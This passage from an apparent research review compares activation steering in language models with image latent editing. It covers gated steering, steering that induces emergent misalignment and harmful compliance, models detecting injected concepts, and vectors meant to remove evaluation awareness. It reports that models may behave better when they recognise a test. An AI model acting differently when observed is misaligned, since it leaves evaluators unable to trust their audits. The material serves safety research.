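A method can guarantee a property of the activations without guaranteeing how the model behaves. MidSteer gives toxicity the covariance with the activations that helpfulness had, but Llama's answers became no more helpful. Zero covariance can also leave information about a concept in the activations. For example, if an activation is 0 without the concept, and equally often 1 or −1 with it, the covariance is zero, but a later layer can detect the concept by squaring the activation. The smallest average change in activations also doesn't ensure the smallest change in the text, because the output is far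 more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and changes when the model receives it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, scale the edit separately for each token:

x′ = (1 − g(x))x + g(x)T(x)

DSAS scales the edit made by any steering method T by g(x), a number between 0 and 1 from a linear classifier. It trains one classifier per layer to distinguish text that needs steering from neutral text. The toxicity experiment used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences as the target, and another 32 non-toxic sentences as controls. A token gets almost the full edit if its activation resembles those from toxic text, and almost none if it resembles those from the controls.

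They compared DSAS with three other conditional methods. CAST either applies the vector or leaves it out, depending on whether a similarity score passes a threshold. MERA scales the edit by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to have little effect on protected inputs, but its number of parameters grows with the square of the activation's length, so it can overfit small datasets. The table shows the toxicity of the answers when each method could raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%:

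| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

DSAS reduced toxicity the most in all three models because it allowed stronger steering before ordinary text got worse. In Gemma, CAST reduced toxicity much less than the ordinary vector did, so conditional steering can also lose much of the target effect.

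DSAS also works in image models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a diffusion model to blur pictures of six subjects, including bananas and castles. The ordinary steering vector blurred every image, while DSAS mostly blurred those that contained the subject. However, DSAS usually blurred the whole picture rather than just the subject.

*Identity-preserving Editing of Multiple Facial Attributes by Learning Global Edit Directions* (2023) describes a related face-editing method that learns one direction per attribute and a network that adjusts the edit to each face. The method scored 10% higher than earlier methods for preserving identity and 7% higher for editing accuracy.

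DSAS adds very little computation, but it depends on its classifiers. If they cannot separate the two kinds of text, they give every token a score near the middle, and the result is close to ordinary steering at reduced strength. DSAS also needs control examples that represent the inputs it is meant to protect.

A gate reduces the number of inputs that receive the edit, but it doesn't make the edit more precise. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. The ordinary vector turned a fairy tale into a passage about programming, while with DSAS it remained a fairy tale. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with DSAS wrote nonsense about numbered files. Averaged over all prompts, the side effects would look small, even though the vector still damaged the text it was meant to change. And if the target is a quality that every answer should have,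 such as warmth, there are few inputs on which the gate could stay closed.

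## What happens in language models that image editing does not show?

Latent editing and activation steering both add a vector to a model's internal representation, but a GAN then produces a single picture, while a language model keeps writing from its own steered words. Steering can also change a language model's character on many topics at once, and the model can answer questions about whether someone has altered its activations. The resulting side effects are hard to predict from image editing, and they complicate the use of steering to test models.

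### No formula for "too far"

Researchers can calculate how unusual an edited GAN code is, but they can't do the same for a steered activation, because training shapes a language model's activations and nobody has a formula for their distribution.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that an activation shifted by a random vector almost surely matches no activation that any prompt would produce. Intuitively, prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a random shift has no chance of landing exactly on one. This is equally true of harmlessly small shifts, so the theorem doesn't establish how large a shift has to be to cause harm.

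*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that ordinary activations lie on or near a surface, and that the rest of the network handles activations less reliably the further they are from it. The paper doesn't specify the surface's shape, so an activation's distance from it has to be measured experimentally. The surface may be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two parts of the curve produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

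Researchers find the limit on steering strength by trial. Gao and colleagues raised the strength in Gemma until the output became corrupted. The largest usable strength was 50 when they steered only the last token of the prompt, 5 for every prompt token, and 3 for both the prompt and the answer. A strength that is safe for one token can therefore corrupt the output when applied to many. The length of activations also varies between layers and models, so Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. This makes strengths easier to compare, but researchers still have to measure the safe fraction.

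### Steered words become input

In a language model, each steered word becomes part of the input for the next. *Right Token, Right Time* uses a simple linear model of this process. If s_t is how strongly the activation at token t expresses the target, then

s_{t+1} = φs_t + (1 − φ)b + gm_t + noise

Here b is the unsteered level, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a shift that carries over from one token to the next. The push from steering one token is g, and m_t is 1 if token t receives the vector and 0 if it doesn't. When every token receives it, small shifts add up, but in this model the average level settles at b + g/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, the total shift is ten times the push from a single token.

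The same equation predicts that the effect of steering one token soon fades. With φ = 0.9, about 0.5% of the shift is left after 50 tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports effects that lasted much longer. Zhu and Zhu steered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters for only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, and it lowered the models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests less. The brief steering also influenced how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of unsteered reasoning.

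In one example, the steered token led the model to write "Sorry" and then refuse. The first word probably contributed much to the refusal, since few answers that begin with an apology go on to comply. Zhu and Zhu can't say whether the generated text or some lasting internal state carries the effect in general. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) offers some evidence that the text does. The activations of a steered text became more similar to its steering vector as the text went on. Paraphrases of the text showed the same trend more weakly, which suggests that part of the vector's influence survives in the content.

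Xenos and colleagues measured the effect over whole conversations. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns, and counted the replies that both expressed the concept and were fluent:

| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations | 52% | 37% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
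| Difference of means, filtered to remove confounds | 93% | 80% |

The ordinary vector lost nearly three quarters of its successes, mainly because the model began repeating itself, while the filtered vector lost about a seventh. Confounds in a vector may therefore do more harm as a conversation goes on, although the ordinary vector already performed badly in the first reply. The prompt also became less effective, so long conversations weaken control even without activation steering.

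In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Adding the same vector to every token restored both traits. Coherence held up over the 5 turns of the honesty test but declined over the 10 turns of the compassion test. This method also caused the most repetition in both tests. Two selective methods, which steered only the tokens on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary, kept the text coherent and repeated less.

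Text that a model has already written can also counteract the steering vector. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic under steering, then corrected itself while the steering continued. The study scored how relevant the continuation was in 447 of these cases. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7. Starting from an unsteered, on-topic passage raised the score to 30.4, and the model's own correction raised it to 54.5. On-topic words therefore explain part of the recovery, and the correction itself has a further effect.

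These experiments measured only the target behaviour and text quality, so they don't show whether a small side effect on another behaviour, such as sycophancy, also grows over a conversation.

### A narrow vector and a broad change

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether a steering vector can also cause it in a model that has not been fine-tuned.

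They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. They gave the original and the copy the same requests, without answers, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations at each layer. They then added these averages to the original model's activations at two to four neighbouring layers while it read a prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. These averages represent what fine-tuning changed, whereas a vector from contrast pairs represents the difference between two sets of texts.

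The test was a set of 313 harmful requests called StrongREJECT. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that was both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
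| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

On a second set of 300 requests, the steered models gave such answers 15% to 62% of the time. In every model and on both sets, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning that the vector came from.

The vector also carried over the harmful behavior better than the programming topic. A judge scored Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers from 0 to 100 for programming content that the question didn't call for. The average was 40 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the steered one. InterFaceGAN's glasses edit in PGGAN similarly changed gender more than glasses. But glasses and gender are correlated in the training photographs, whereas few people would guess from a collection of insecure code that the vector would make a model help with disinformation.

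Whether a vector produced harmful answers depended on the fine-tuning it came from. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also produced harmful answers. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced none on either set, and nearly all the answers were coherent. However, the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 10% of the StrongREJECT requests, so a vector can leave out a side effect of the training it came from.

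Of the settings Cao and colleagues tried in Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 2.5 across the first 16 layers had the worst rate, 37.4%. At strength 5 the rate was zero because only four of the 313 answers were coherent. Reducing the vectors to one dimension also gave a rate of zero, while ten dimensions gave 13.4%, so a single direction did not account for the harmful change. Small differences between settings may mean little, since two experiments with the same layers and strength gave 23.3% and 33.6%.

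The results are stronger evidence for a loss of refusals than for a broad change of character. Both sets consist of openly harmful requests, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to ordinary questions. They also cite conflicting results from earlier steering experiments, one of which found little spread between domains.

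Broad effects can also be useful. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy that had developed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice. The copy's score on a standard honesty test rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, above the ordinary model's 56%. The vector came from stories about an assistant hiding its own mistakes, so its effect again extended well beyond the examples used to create it.

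### Models that report being steered

Unlike an image generator, which outputs only pictures, a language model can be asked about an edit to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic first released in 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. The injected vectors represented 50 random words. Each vector was the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average activation for other words.

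An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own steered text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

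A vector that just made "yes" more likely would also raise the detection rate. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose usual answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The check matters because *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

Later studies found that open models can also detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. The version without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Removing the chat model's refusal direction, an edit meant to stop refusals, had a large side effect on how the model reported its own state. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 7.3%.

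Researchers disagree about what the models detect. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), one group of critics argues that models detect an anomaly but can't reliably name the concept, and often guess a common word. The paper itself asks whether detection is anything more than sensitivity to irregular activations. Even that sensitivity could cause side effects, because a model's response to an anomaly could change its answer in ways unrelated to the vector's meaning.

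Models rarely detect injected concepts in ordinary conditions. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. But training can make detection common. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model in *Steering Awareness* (2025) detected 95.5% of injected concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes that in safety research, a steered model may comply because it has detected the steering.

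### Steering away the awareness of a test

Developers want to know how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. One possible solution is to find a steering vector for "this is an evaluation", subtract it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to steer a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The model produces a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation, so the marker can be used to check whether the steering has reached its target. Adding a sentence to the prompt that said the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors worked less well, so developers can't assume that a vector has removed the awareness.

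Even if subtracting the evaluation vector works as intended, worse behaviour could be a side effect. The subtraction might weaken refusals directly, or disturb the model enough to make it careless. Repeating the test with random or unrelated vectors of the same length can help separate these explanations. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of scenarios without steering, 4% with random vectors and 12% with the evaluation vector subtracted. The rise from 2% to 4% estimates the effect of disturbing the model by that amount, and the other 8 points depend on the vector's direction.

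*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors of the same length on simple word tasks. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four other vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09, so the direction clearly mattered. In the second model, the effect was less specific to the intended vector.

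A clear gap still leaves several explanations open:

- Vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally. Random vectors hardly changed behaviour in Ong and colleagues' experiment, so almost any meaningful vector would do more. Vectors for unrelated concepts, matched by how much they change the model's predictions, would make a fairer comparison.
- The evaluation vector may contain something else. If the test prompts used to build it were also more harmful than the everyday ones, subtracting it could make harmful requests look ordinary. This is the problem of confounded contrast pairs again, and random vectors don't share the confound.
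- The model may react to the steering itself. In Lindsey's experiments, random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported any injection, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. A random vector is therefore a poor control for a reaction that a concept vector is more likely to trigger.

In the word-task study, when the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to a particular word. An evaluation vector with the same fault could stop a model from writing that it is being tested while the model still behaves as if it were. *SteerCheck* (2026) treats this as a general problem for audits and examines which controls researchers need before they attribute a change in behaviour to the concept the vector is named after.

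### Which image lessons survive

Without a formula for the distribution of a language model's activations, we can't calculate a safe steering strength in advance, as we can for a GAN. We can still compare edits at the same amount of intended change, as Attribute Dependency does, because that doesn't require the formula.

A cross-effect matrix measured on single replies misses any compounding over a conversation, so researchers would need to measure it again later in the conversation. White's repairs are also more valuable if confounds do more damage over time.

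The most useful precedent for broad changes of character is the earrings that Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed only after collecting their ratings. People editing images could look at the whole picture, but someone who steers a model for coding might never see how it answers a question about medicine. The tests therefore have to include topics far from the target.

Nothing in image editing corresponds to a language model detecting that it has been steered. Image edits have, however, been used as tests, as steering is. When Denton and colleagues audited a smile detector, their makeup edit sometimes also removed a beard, so either change could have affected the detector's output. A developer who subtracts an evaluation vector to test a language model faces the same uncertainty about causes, but has no image in which to spot the unintended changes.
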